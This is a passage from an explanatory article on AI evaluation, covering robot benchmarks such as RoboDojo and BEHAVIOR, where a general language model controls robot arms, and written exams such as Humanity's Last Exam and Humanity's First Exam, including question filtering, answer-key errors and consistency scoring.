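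Even with these precautions, Figure chose the chores, the homes and the time limits. It presumably knew from its own laboratories which chores the robot did well, and it could decide whether to publish the results. Three chores are also very few. They cover walking, soft and rigid objects, and the use of both hands, but none involves liquids, heat, or anything fragile.

The homes may have been easier than lived-in ones. 极客公园 wrote that they looked rather like 30 well-lit show flats, and 爱范儿 listed things a rented home might lack, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable down the side of the sofa. Both are impressions from video, and Figure could address them by repeating the test with families at home.

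The four hours of published video, which run at normal speed, can show only part of the test. In the demonstration that 智东西 describes, folding four towels took more than five minutes, and at that speed the 140 towel trials alone would last nearly 12 hours. Other laboratories also can't repeat the trials unless Figure supplies a robot and the policies.

RoboArena is much stronger in this respect. Outside evaluators pick the tasks and judge each policy against competitors on the same kind of arm. A company that wants to know whether its policy beats π0.5 can get a more trustworthy answer there than by testing both in its own laboratory. But the test would cover an arm on a table, mostly moving objects from one place to another. RoboArena cannot show whether a robot can walk around a bed it has never seen and pull the duvet straight, or how often it would finish the job.

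One test could combine these strengths. An independent laboratory could rent the homes, choose the chores after the companies had submitted their robots, and have people score whole chores from video. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University proposes another useful measure, how long a robot can work before somebody has to step in. The main obstacle would be cost. With 140 attempts per chore, as in Figure's trials, the laboratory could reliably separate two robots with middling success rates on a chore only if those rates differed by about 12 percentage points. Detecting a three-point difference would take more than 2,000 attempts per robot, and somebody would have to reset the chore before each one, for example by unmaking the bed.

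## RoboDojo: general-purpose language models as robot controllers

Nearly all the robot policies in the tests so far learned their movements from recordings. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that takes text and images as input, outperformed 40 trained policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which two robot arms work at a table. Nobody had fine-tuned the model on robot data for the test.

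The result could mean that robot benchmarks have begun to measure general intelligence, depending on how Astra controlled the arms and which tasks gave it the lead.

### The five categories

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe a benchmark of 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. They sort the simulated tasks into five categories:

| Category | Tasks | What it tests | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
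| Generalization | 12 | Doing a job in changed surroundings | Folding clothes |
| Memory | 6 | Acting on something no longer in view | Matching an object that has left on a conveyor belt |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Completing many dependent steps | Sorting objects into several places |
| Precision | 8 | Moving accurately | Pushing tubes into narrow holes |
| Open | 8 | Following an unfamiliar request that needs familiar skills | Picking up whichever object the instruction names |

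Each policy makes 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in all. In half of the attempts at generalization tasks, the simulator changes the lighting, background and objects and adds as many as 25 pieces of clutter. Entrants can train on 100 demonstrations of each task in the first four categories. Chen and colleagues supply none for the open tasks, to test whether a policy can apply what it learned elsewhere.

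The overall result is the average of the five category averages. Memory has half as many tasks as generalization, so each memory task counts twice as much as each generalization task.

The real tasks use three types of two-armed robot, with ten attempts per task. Before each attempt, an evaluator lays a transparent picture of the intended layout over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score the video without knowing which policy they are watching. The real tasks differ from the simulated ones, so the gap between a policy's simulated and real success rates doesn't measure how well its skills carry over to reality.

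### How a language model moves the arms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had Astra choose every movement target in the simulated tasks. Each attempt went as follows:

1. Astra received a description of the robot, the instruction, and a short text adapted from RoboDojo's documentation. The text explained the task and how the simulator scores it, but gave no sequence of movements.
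2. It received three colour images, one from a head camera and one from each wrist, together with the position of both arms and the number of simulation steps left.
3. It replied with a target for one or both grippers. A full target has 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for position, three for angle and one for how far the gripper is open. It could also give up.
4. Conventional software with no learned parts checked the target and planned a path for the joints. If the target was out of reach, the arm stayed still and Astra got an error message.
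5. The arm moved, and Astra received new images and a report of how far the gripper had ended up from its target.
6. The loop repeated until the simulator registered success, the steps ran out or Astra had used its 100 replies.

Astra had no ready-made commands such as "pick" or "place". To pick up a pair of scissors, it had to estimate the hinge's position from 2D images, lower the gripper over it and close the fingers. In one attempt it noted that the fingers had stopped before closing fully, and lifted the scissors a few millimetres to check the grip. The harness kept all the earlier text but only the two latest sets of images, so in the memory tasks Astra had to rely on its notes.

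"No fine-tuning" means nobody adjusted the model for this test. Astra may still have learned about robots, or even about RoboDojo, in its original training, and Zhang and colleagues had no way to measure this.

### Where Astra led and where it trailed

Astra completed 472 of its 2,100 attempts. These are its success rates beside those of the two strongest trained policies, DM0.5 and G0.5:

| Category | Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
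| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 12.83% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 7.33% |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Open | 31.00% | 2.08% | 1.58% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 14.88% |

Astra's lead of 3.1 points over DM0.5 is too large to be luck with this many attempts. Other language models did far worse with the same controls. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 0.88%, and DeepSeek-Flash, tested on ten attempts per task, averaged 1.92%. So the software that turns targets into joint movements can't account for Astra's result.

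The differences between individual tasks are even larger. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy managed more than 4.7%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, against 78.7% for G0.5. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues saw Astra choose the right tile to match an opponent's play, but it failed all 50 attempts at the task, which G0.5 completed 90% of the time.

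The results are consistent with Astra understanding these tasks and lacking only the dexterity, but the controls may also have limited its performance. Astra could only name one target after another, which is a poor way to express a movement that depends on continuous contact, and it had no direct measurement of distance. Zhang and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these limits from those of gaps in its physical knowledge.

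### Changing the weights

The ranking also depends on giving the five categories equal weight. The published averages are:

- Astra: (30.50 + 38.67 + 8.25 + 4.00 + 31.00) / 5 = 22.48
- DM0.5: (10.95 + 47.44 + 19.50 + 16.75 + 2.08) / 5 = 19.34

Suppose a manufacturer cares more about accurate work and long jobs, and counts those two categories double. The weights now add up to seven:

- Astra: (30.50 + 38.67 + 2 × 8.25 + 2 × 4.00 + 31.00) / 7 = 17.8
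- DM0.5: (10.95 + 47.44 + 2 × 19.50 + 2 × 16.75 + 2.08) / 7 = 19.0

Doubling the weight of the two categories moves DM0.5 into first place, and G0.5 also overtakes Astra with 18.2. Astra and DM0.5 already tie when the two categories count about 1.65 times as much as the others.

Counting every task equally is also reasonable, and it favours Astra, which stays at 22.5% while DM0.5 drops to 17.2%. DM0.5 drops because memory, its best category, has the fewest tasks. Leaving out the open tasks puts DM0.5 ahead again, at 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. Equal weights are a convention, and a buyer who knows what work the robot will do should choose different ones.

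### More than twice the score with the same model

The reversal applies only to the harness that Zhang and colleagues used. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) later averaged 51.6% on RoboDojo with the same model. Astra wrote short Python programs that called geometric functions the researchers had prepared, instead of naming one target at a time. A program could check whether a grasp had worked and try again without waiting for another reply from the model. Astra still had only colour images and no help from a trained policy.

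With this harness, Astra beat the best public entry in each of the five categories, so no weighting of the categories would put a trained policy back in front. The trained policies had improved too. Si and colleagues report a 19.4-point lead over the top entry, which means that entry had reached about 32%.

The model's weights were the same in both studies, so the extra 29 points came from the harness and the settings. Writing programs probably accounts for only part of the gain. Si and colleagues tested Astra with the same functions on 700 test cases from three other simulated benchmarks. It succeeded in 63.1% of cases when it had to call the functions one at a time and in 71.7% when it could combine them in programs. The prepared functions may explain much of the rest of the gain on RoboDojo.

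Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested Astra on RoboDojo with a third harness and ten attempts per task, and it scored 26.92%. They included demonstrations in the prompt, but the evidence on whether these help is mixed. Zhang and colleagues had given Astra one demonstration from a different layout of the same task, and its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration used images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it used words. On five tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, Zhou and colleagues used demonstrations that combined images, words and recorded movements, and success rose from 64% to 86%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks and the demonstration formats differed.

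### Practice in BEHAVIOR's simulated homes

Astra also controlled a robot in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the Q-score gives partial credit for unfinished chores. Larchenko and colleagues used it instead of their trained policy on 14 of the 100 tasks. Astra's average Q-score on those tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy.

Astra had first practised on training versions of the tasks. It saved the scene just before a difficult step, tried the step and checked which goal conditions it had met. After several failures, it compared its movements with a human demonstration, restored the scene and tried again. When an attempt worked, it wrote down the procedure. The team then froze the whole conversation and started each test from a fresh copy, without the tools for saving scenes and checking goals.

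The model's weights stayed fixed, but the test was not zero-shot, because only the layouts were new. The model had already practiced, like an employee who arrives with detailed notes from rehearsal. Learning from practice in this way is itself a general skill that the trained policy lacks.

The comparison overstates Astra's advantage over trained policies as a group. The team practised 27 tasks and chose 14 on which its own policy was weak and either Astra had done better in trials or the policy had scored close to zero. On one of these, installing smoke detectors, Astra got a perfect Q-score and the team's policy got 0.10, but A²-MEAS installed the detectors in all ten of its public attempts.

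Astra's effect on the team's overall result was also modest. Using Astra on 14 of the 100 tasks would add 14 × (0.639 − 0.108) / 100, or about 0.07, to the policy's Q-score of 0.392. The actual entry gained only about 0.05, because the team ran out of time before it could include all of Astra's attempts.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a much cheaper open model, has also done well in these homes. *Robo Harness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) used it on the first ten tasks of the 2025 challenge. The model marks points on the camera image, and the harness tracks them and works out where they are in space. The model then specifies a geometric relation, such as two points on a held object lining up with two points on a shelf, and the harness finds a movement that achieves it.

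This system had an average Q-score of 0.445, compared with 0.348 for G0.5, the best trained policy in the comparison. It was ahead on eight of the ten tasks, but with only five attempts at each, the overall lead could be luck. A person had also written out the procedure for every task, so the model's main contribution was carrying out a plan in a changing scene, which is still a substantial part of the job.

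### Dividing the work with a trained policy

If Astra is good at deciding what to do and trained policies are better at moving, combining them should help. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested this on ten RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each. In the hybrid system, the trained policy π0.5 proposed a series of movements, and Astra let the first few go ahead or replaced them with its own.

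The hybrid succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%), compared with 13 (26%) for Astra alone. Published results for π0.5 alone imply about 16% on the same mix of tasks. The policy supplied 85.6% of the hybrid's control steps, so Astra made a large difference by changing a small share of the movements. Partial-credit scores improved most for putting bottles in a bin, from 36 out of 100 with Astra alone to 100 with the hybrid.

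The gain depends on how well the policy suits the tasks. This version of π0.5 had been trained on RoboDojo's demonstrations. The policy had no such training for ten mostly pick-and-place tasks from NVIDIA's RoboLab, and it succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts. Astra alone succeeded in 49 and the hybrid in 46. The three-attempt difference may be chance, but the policy's suggestions clearly didn't help.

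### Jointed hands and real objects

Most of these tests use two-fingered grippers. Zhou and colleagues also tried Astra on RoboCasa GR1, a set of 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid with jointed hands. It succeeded in 18.96% of attempts, compared with 60.50% for OpenWAM-α and 37.00% for π0.5, both trained policies. But on RoboTwin 2.0, which uses two arms with grippers, Astra beat OpenWAM-α by 76.0% to 66.8%.

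Zhou and colleagues suspect that the hands explain the difference, because Astra has to work out the position of every finger, while a trained policy has learned with that same body. The success rates alone can't confirm this, but they do show that Astra's lead on one robot benchmark is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

There is less evidence from real robots. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They kept records of 33 attempts, one of which fully succeeded. These are only the records left from an interrupted test, so one in 33 isn't a fair estimate of Astra's success rate.

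Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, did finish a real test. They built 16 household tasks twice, once on a table with two real arms and once in a simulator that copied the objects, cameras and friction. Astra made three attempts at each task in each setting. The tasks have three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Example | Simulated | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a good grip and line things up | Putting one cup inside another | 66.7% | 80.0% |
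| Also control force during steady contact | Wiping a whiteboard | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also let go and take a new grip partway through | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0% | 0% |
| All 16 tasks | | 41.7% | 45.8% |

For ten of the 16 tasks, Astra succeeded the same number of times in simulation as on the real robot, and for the other six the number differed by one. This is encouraging for using simulators in place of real robots, but in all ten matching tasks Astra either succeeded every time (three tasks) or failed every time (seven). The test shows that this simulator can separate tasks Astra can do from tasks it can't. With only three attempts per task, it provides little evidence about whether a 40% success rate in simulation would also be 40% in reality.

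The 0% success rate at the hardest level is based on only 12 attempts in each setting. A robot with a true success rate of 22% would fail all 12 about 5% of the time. Even so, these tasks are plainly much harder for Astra than placing a cup.

### How fair the comparisons are

Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a description of each RoboDojo task and its scoring, but didn't rerun the trained policies with the same text. The descriptions may have helped Astra take first place. However, the trained policies could learn from 100 demonstrations of most tasks, which is arguably far more help than a few paragraphs. GPT-5.5 also had the descriptions and still failed nearly every time.

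These replies are convincing for four of the categories. But in the open category, where Astra's lead is largest, the trained policies had neither demonstrations nor descriptions. They might not have made much use of the descriptions, but nobody has tested this. Running Astra without the descriptions would show how much they matter.

Time is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a robot. The simulation pauses while the model generates a reply. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 28 minutes per attempt on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long as a family of trained policies took. In BEHAVIOR, a typical attempt by Astra cost tens of dollars and took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the events it simulated. The rules allow every entrant up to 30 times as long. The Galbot Team had Astra steer a simulated walking robot for 30 seconds, which took 250 replies averaging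 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours, and a real robot would have fallen over long before the first reply.

For some tasks the delay doesn't matter because the objects, such as a cup on a table, stay where they are. Yu and colleagues' real-world tests set no time limit, and Astra completed nearly half of its attempts despite the delay. A paused simulator is therefore a fair test of whether a model can work out what to do next, but not of catching, balancing or working beside people.

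Depth data, which gives the distance to each point in an image, can't explain the RoboDojo results, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Si and colleagues used it. Larchenko and colleagues and Qu and colleagues did use it in BEHAVIOR, where the rules make it available to everyone, and it clearly helped. When Larchenko and colleagues' agent estimated positions from ordinary images, its grasps missed by centimetres. Simulated depth reduced the worst error to about a thousandth of a millimetre, far smaller than the error of any depth camera a household robot could carry.

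Astra doesn't always need such exact data. On four LIBERO-Plus tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that it succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with images alone, 60.0% when they added the cameras' position and lens settings, and 67.5% with a perfect depth map. Each figure comes from 40 attempts, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

Several of these studies can fairly be criticized for how they selected tasks, but in the main study, Zhang and colleagues ran all 42 RoboDojo tasks, including the many that Astra failed. Larchenko and colleagues picked their 14 tasks partly by how well Astra had done on them, and the Galbot Team favoured tasks on which π0.5 was weak. Their results show what Astra can add in such cases, but shouldn't be generalized to a whole benchmark.

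### Whether robot benchmarks now measure general intelligence

Astra, a general-purpose model, beat specialised policies on a robot benchmark. This doesn't show that the benchmark measures general intelligence, because a system can reach a similar score without being general. DM0.5 averaged 19.34% after training on robot data, but it isn't suited to unrelated work such as drafting a contract.

GPT-5.5 is an even clearer counterexample to the idea that RoboDojo's average measures general intelligence. It can do a much wider range of work than any robot policy, yet it ranked 33rd of the 43 systems that Zhang and colleagues compared, below 30 trained policies.

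Narrow training can also raise a language model's robot score. Si and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to write robot programs, using only 45 test cases. Its success rate on tasks and benchmarks it had never seen rose from 18.8% to 44.1%, higher than that of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training. There is no reason to think the smaller model had also overtaken the larger one at law or chemistry.

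In Zhang and colleagues' test, Astra completed 31% of the open tasks, while no trained policy completed more than 4.42%. Completing these tasks requires a system to interpret an unfamiliar request, connect it to what the cameras show and handle objects well enough to finish. Astra did this with the same weights it uses for programming and office work, which is direct evidence of general-purpose capability.

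That evidence depends as much on Astra's prior training as on its score. The open tasks are public, so a company could record demonstrations of all eight and train a policy that reaches 31% or more. That score would show only that the policy had learned those eight tasks. To measure generality, a leaderboard therefore has to list what each entrant trained on and keep adding tasks that no entrant has seen.

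The results also bear on whether a model without a body understands physical situations. The hybrid system resembles the case of the paralysed guest who directs a friend in a strange kitchen, with π0.5 as the friend. Astra's corrections roughly tripled the policy's success rate, which would be hard to explain if Astra had no grasp of what was happening on the table. But Astra did more than give directions, since it also controlled the arms itself for 14.4% of the steps.

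Astra's failures are harder to interpret. When it can't unscrew a bottle cap, it may be unable to work out how to change grip without losing progress, or the arms may make the job too awkward. The arms in Yu and colleagues' tests have no force sensors, and the model controls how wide the gripper opens but not how hard it squeezes. As with the coffee test, a person could help separate these explanations by trying the same task with the same arms, seeing only the camera images and typing one target at a time.

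## Written exams: Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

A system taking a written exam only has to give answers, so awkward robot arms can't affect its score. Two recent examples are Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has questions at the limits of expert knowledge, and Humanity's First Exam, which has questions that most people find easy. In late 2026 the best models score about 74% on HLE and 96% to 98% on Humanity's First Exam, but how researchers chose the questions affects what both scores mean.

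### How experts and models chose the questions

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular exam covering many academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder replacement. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects, including classical ballet and quantum mechanics. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of an ancient tombstone inscription (reproduced in Texas A&M, 2026).

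The questions went through four stages:

1. A contributor submitted a question with its answer and a worked solution.
2. Several leading models tried it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short exact answer survived only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question survived if at most one model got it right, since that one might have guessed.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject scored the question and suggested improvements.
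4. The organisers and a group of trained reviewers picked the final set.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models could not answer correctly. About 13,000 questions met that standard and went to the reviewers, and the public exam has 2,500. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public questions.

### What the filter does to the scores

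Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and the best available model can answer 600 of them. If the organisers delete those 600, the model scores 0% on the remaining 400, even though it could answer most of the questions submitted.

A newer model can answer 640 of the original 1,000 questions, including 560 that the old model could answer and 80 that it couldn't. It scores 20% on the exam (80 out of 400), although it improved by four percentage points on the full set. Even a model that was no better overall, but could answer a slightly different 600, would score above zero. The exam also doesn't show that the newer model fails 40 questions the old model could answer, because the organisers deleted those questions.

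Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low early scores were partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. GPT-4o scored 2.7%. If every multiple-choice question had five options, someone who guessed at those and left the rest blank would score about 4.8%. o1 scored 8.0%, even though it had helped filter the questions. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it sometimes gets a question right that it got wrong before.

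The filter can't explain most of the later rise in scores, though. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking weren't used in the filtering, yet they scored only 3.0% and 6.6%, so models of that generation evidently gained a few points at most from being left out of it.

Testing only the hard questions has a larger effect. In the example, a model that scores 74% on the surviving 400 and still answers the other 600 correctly gets 896 of the original 1,000 right. On the full set, scores rise from 60% to about 90%, which is real progress but a smaller gain than the rise from 0% to 74% on the surviving questions.

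The filter also makes models look more overconfident than they are. Phan and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answers and found calibration errors (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 73% or more. A model that is 80% sure of each of 100 answers and gets 80 of them right is well calibrated. But if the organisers keep only the 20 questions it got wrong, it will seem to be 80% sure and always wrong.

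### From 8% to 74.2%

These are some of the high scores since the exam appeared:

| Date | Score | Model and conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 8.0% | o1, full exam |
| April 2025 | 18.8% | Top entry on the preview version |
| February 2026 | 48.4% | Gemini 3 |
| June 2026 | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, text-only questions |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools |

The April figure is from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), a leaderboard run by one of the exam's two makers. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports the Gemini score, and Anthropic published the latest score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was a good forecast.

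The rows aren't strictly comparable. The June score, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which used only the 2,158 questions without images. In November the model had tools, which can let it look things up or run calculations. The November model was also newer, so the two scores alone can't show how much of the 21-point rise came from the model and how much from the different test conditions.

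Web search matters especially when an exam's questions are public. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers used the search models of early 2025 to flag questions whose answers might be easy to find online, and removed those that were. Better search tools may now find answers that those models missed.

### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key also helps a question get through the filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail.

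Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 970. Filtering out the questions they solve leaves 194 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 3% to 13%.

Reviewers were supposed to catch bad questions, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to fully check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers had students solve a sample of the questions and rewarded people who found errors. They estimate that experts still disagree with 15.4% of the public set, and with about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health.

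A stored answer can be right even when reviewers disagree about it. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer. But outside checks have found many mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose stored answer was wrong or physically impossible.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, judging 668 questions sound as written, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some repairs concerned only the worked solution, so these counts don't show that most of the answers were wrong. After the repairs, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the gain came from those questions, they made up about a quarter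 of the questions compared.

That estimate may be somewhat high. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between the models and the answer key as one sign of a faulty question. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it's more likely to catch those that lower models' scores than those where a model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85%. A score of 74.2% would already be close to that ceiling, and a score of 95% would suggest that the model had learned the answer key.

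The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, scored 37%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The gap is wide enough to show that HLE-Diamond still separates strong models. Because the test is shorter, the margin of error on the 68% is about three points either way, compared with less than two for a similar score on the full exam. But this random error is less of a problem than a faulty answer key, because the margin can be calculated.

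### Easy questions that models get wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to test basic skills rather than expert knowledge. They collected popular social-media posts in which leading models made silly mistakes, worked out which skills were involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

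Kelly and colleagues also filtered these questions. Five models tried each candidate four times, and the researchers kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This filter is far less strict than HLE's. If every model gets a certain question right 97% of the time, there is a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 tries (1 − 0.97²⁰), so nearly half of such questions would get in.

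The exam still isn't a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues required a mistake on each question and also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The error rates are therefore probably higher than a user would see on everyday questions of the same difficulty.

The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

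### Being right every time

The strictest score requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly on repeated tries. Take an invented set of results for the coffee mugs, with four tries at each version:

| Version | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | right | right | right | right |
| New wording | right | right | right | right |
| Different mugs | right | wrong | right | right |
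| New layout | right | right | right | right |

The model got 15 of 16 answers right, so its ordinary accuracy is 94%. It would get full marks if it only had to solve each version once in four tries. Under the consistency rule, it scores zero for this family because it made one mistake.

On the real exam, the five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and could solve every family when they had four chances. Under the consistency rule, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further, and one scored just 18.6% even though it could solve nearly every family when it had several chances.

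The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The leading models do much better, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. If about 3% of answers are wrong and about 14% of families contain a mistake, the models get roughly one in five answers wrong in those families. They may always get one of the four versions wrong, or they may occasionally get any of the four wrong.

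This matters to users because occasional slips on a question that a model usually gets right are harder to guard against than consistent errors. If a model always miscounts mugs of a certain shape, users can work around the error once they've noticed it.

The rule that all 16 answers in a family must be right would be demanding for people too. Someone who got each answer right 99% of the time would get all 16 right in only 85% of families, so the 85.8% isn't necessarily a failure that people would avoid. "Easy for people" means that most people can do these tasks, though they may sometimes slip. A fair comparison would require people to sit the exam under the same rule.

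A consistency test also needs an almost perfect answer key, since one wrong answer in the key can spoil the result for a whole family of questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) addressed this by revising older tests so that a perfect score was reasonable to expect. It then looked for the hardest test on which a model got everything right. HLE couldn't support this kind of analysis, because a model would have to reproduce the errors in the answer key to score 100%.

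### What the exams capture and what they leave out

HLE measures specialised knowledge and the ability to reason from it to a definite answer. It covers a hundred subjects at a level no single person could match in all of them. Humanity's First Exam covers much more basic skills, such as counting and following instructions, which are largely assumed in a test of expert knowledge.

A model's total score can hide uneven performance across subjects. On HLE's text questions, the early model o3-mini scored 13.4% to DeepSeek-R1's 8.5%. Its lead came mainly from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% to R1's 9.1%. In the humanities it did worse than R1, scoring 5.2% to R1's 10.4%. Mathematics makes up a large share of HLE, so models that are good at it tend to get higher totals.

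There's also a difference between breadth of subject and breadth of task. A question about ballet and a question about marine biology require different knowledge, but in both cases the system reads a question and gives a short answer. General-purpose capability includes other kinds of work, and the exams test very little of it:

- **Acting:** nothing in the exam changes in response to what the model does. Models with tools can search or calculate, but they don't have to keep a job going while the situation around them changes.
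- **Learning over time:** each question starts afresh, so a model's last answer benefits from nothing it worked out along the way.
- **Recovering from mistakes:** a robot that drops a boxing glove can see it on the floor and pick it up. A model that misremembers a hummingbird's anatomy gets no sign that anything has gone wrong.

Phan and colleagues accept most of this. They say a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but wouldn't by itself show that a model could do research on its own, let alone that it was artificial general intelligence.

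The main argument for written exams is that they are cheap and easy to run. In June, running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam cost about $2,174, a record high for Artificial Analysis but only about a dollar per question. A single attempt by GPT-6 Astra in BEHAVIOR's simulated homes cost tens of dollars. Tests on real robots also need a person to reset the scene between attempts.

Exams are also easy to repeat because every model can get the same question, with no differences in lighting or in how carefully somebody reset the scene. Kelly and colleagues left out tools and multi-step work so that the results would depend on the model and not on its harness. HLE loses some of this advantage when one company reports a score with tools and another reports one without.

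Tung Nguyen, who contributed questions to HLE, told Texas A&M that without accurate tests, policymakers and users may misunderstand what AI can do. That's a good argument for exams like HLE, provided people don't treat the score as a measure of other abilities. A low score in a field is useful evidence that a model isn't ready to advise on it, but a model with a high score may still be unable to carry out a project in that field.

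### Whether poor vision explains robots' failures

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. How surprising this is depends on how many of the questions were visual. If half were, mistakes were 2.7 times as common on those as on the rest. Extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols, which is more telling than the overall share of errors. This is what one would expect if a model misreads a picture and then reasons carefully from the wrong facts.

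*Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) supports the same conclusion with 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. People got 93.1% right and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6%. The paper attributes 94% of the models' errors to missed visual details and 5% to faulty logic.

Judging a gap is similar to what a robot has to do, so poor vision plausibly causes some failures in robot tasks too. This seems most likely for language models that control robots directly. Astra did better on LIBERO-Plus tasks when it had exact depth data as well as images, though it made so few attempts that it's just possible the gain was luck.

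Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because Astra still failed about a third of the attempts in which it had the depth data, and GPT-5 failed most of LongAct's household jobs even though the simulator picked out the objects for it. Better vision also wouldn't let a robot measure how hard it was squeezing a bottle cap.

A more direct test would run the same model on the same simulated chores twice, once with camera images and once with a written list of every object's true position and state. The difference in success rates would show how much poor perception lowers performance. Neither of the two picture tests can show this, since a model can count mugs correctly without knowing where a handle is to within a centimetre.

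The exams tested general-purpose models, so they are even weaker evidence about trained robot policies. The policies that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing in LIBERO may have had no trouble detecting that it was gone, but they repeated a movement that had worked in training, regardless of what the cameras showed.

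## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games

Tests of skill can reward narrow training like that of the LIBERO policies. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argues that a test of intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit whose ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives AI systems unfamiliar games without instructions.

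### Buying skill

Chollet's argument rests on three premises:

1. Built-in knowledge or enough practice can make a system very good at one task without making it better at others.
2. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks.
3. Tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen can measure that efficiency.

To show how practice can produce skill, Chollet describes a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and looks up the closest match whenever it has to act. It could play that game superbly, but no other. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI Five's public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

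Practice on enough different tasks might produce general ability, and language models are some evidence that it does. Even *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the benchmark, accepts that recent reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they were trained on. Chollet's argument is compatible with this, because it requires only that practice can produce skill without generality, and LIBERO shows that it sometimes does.

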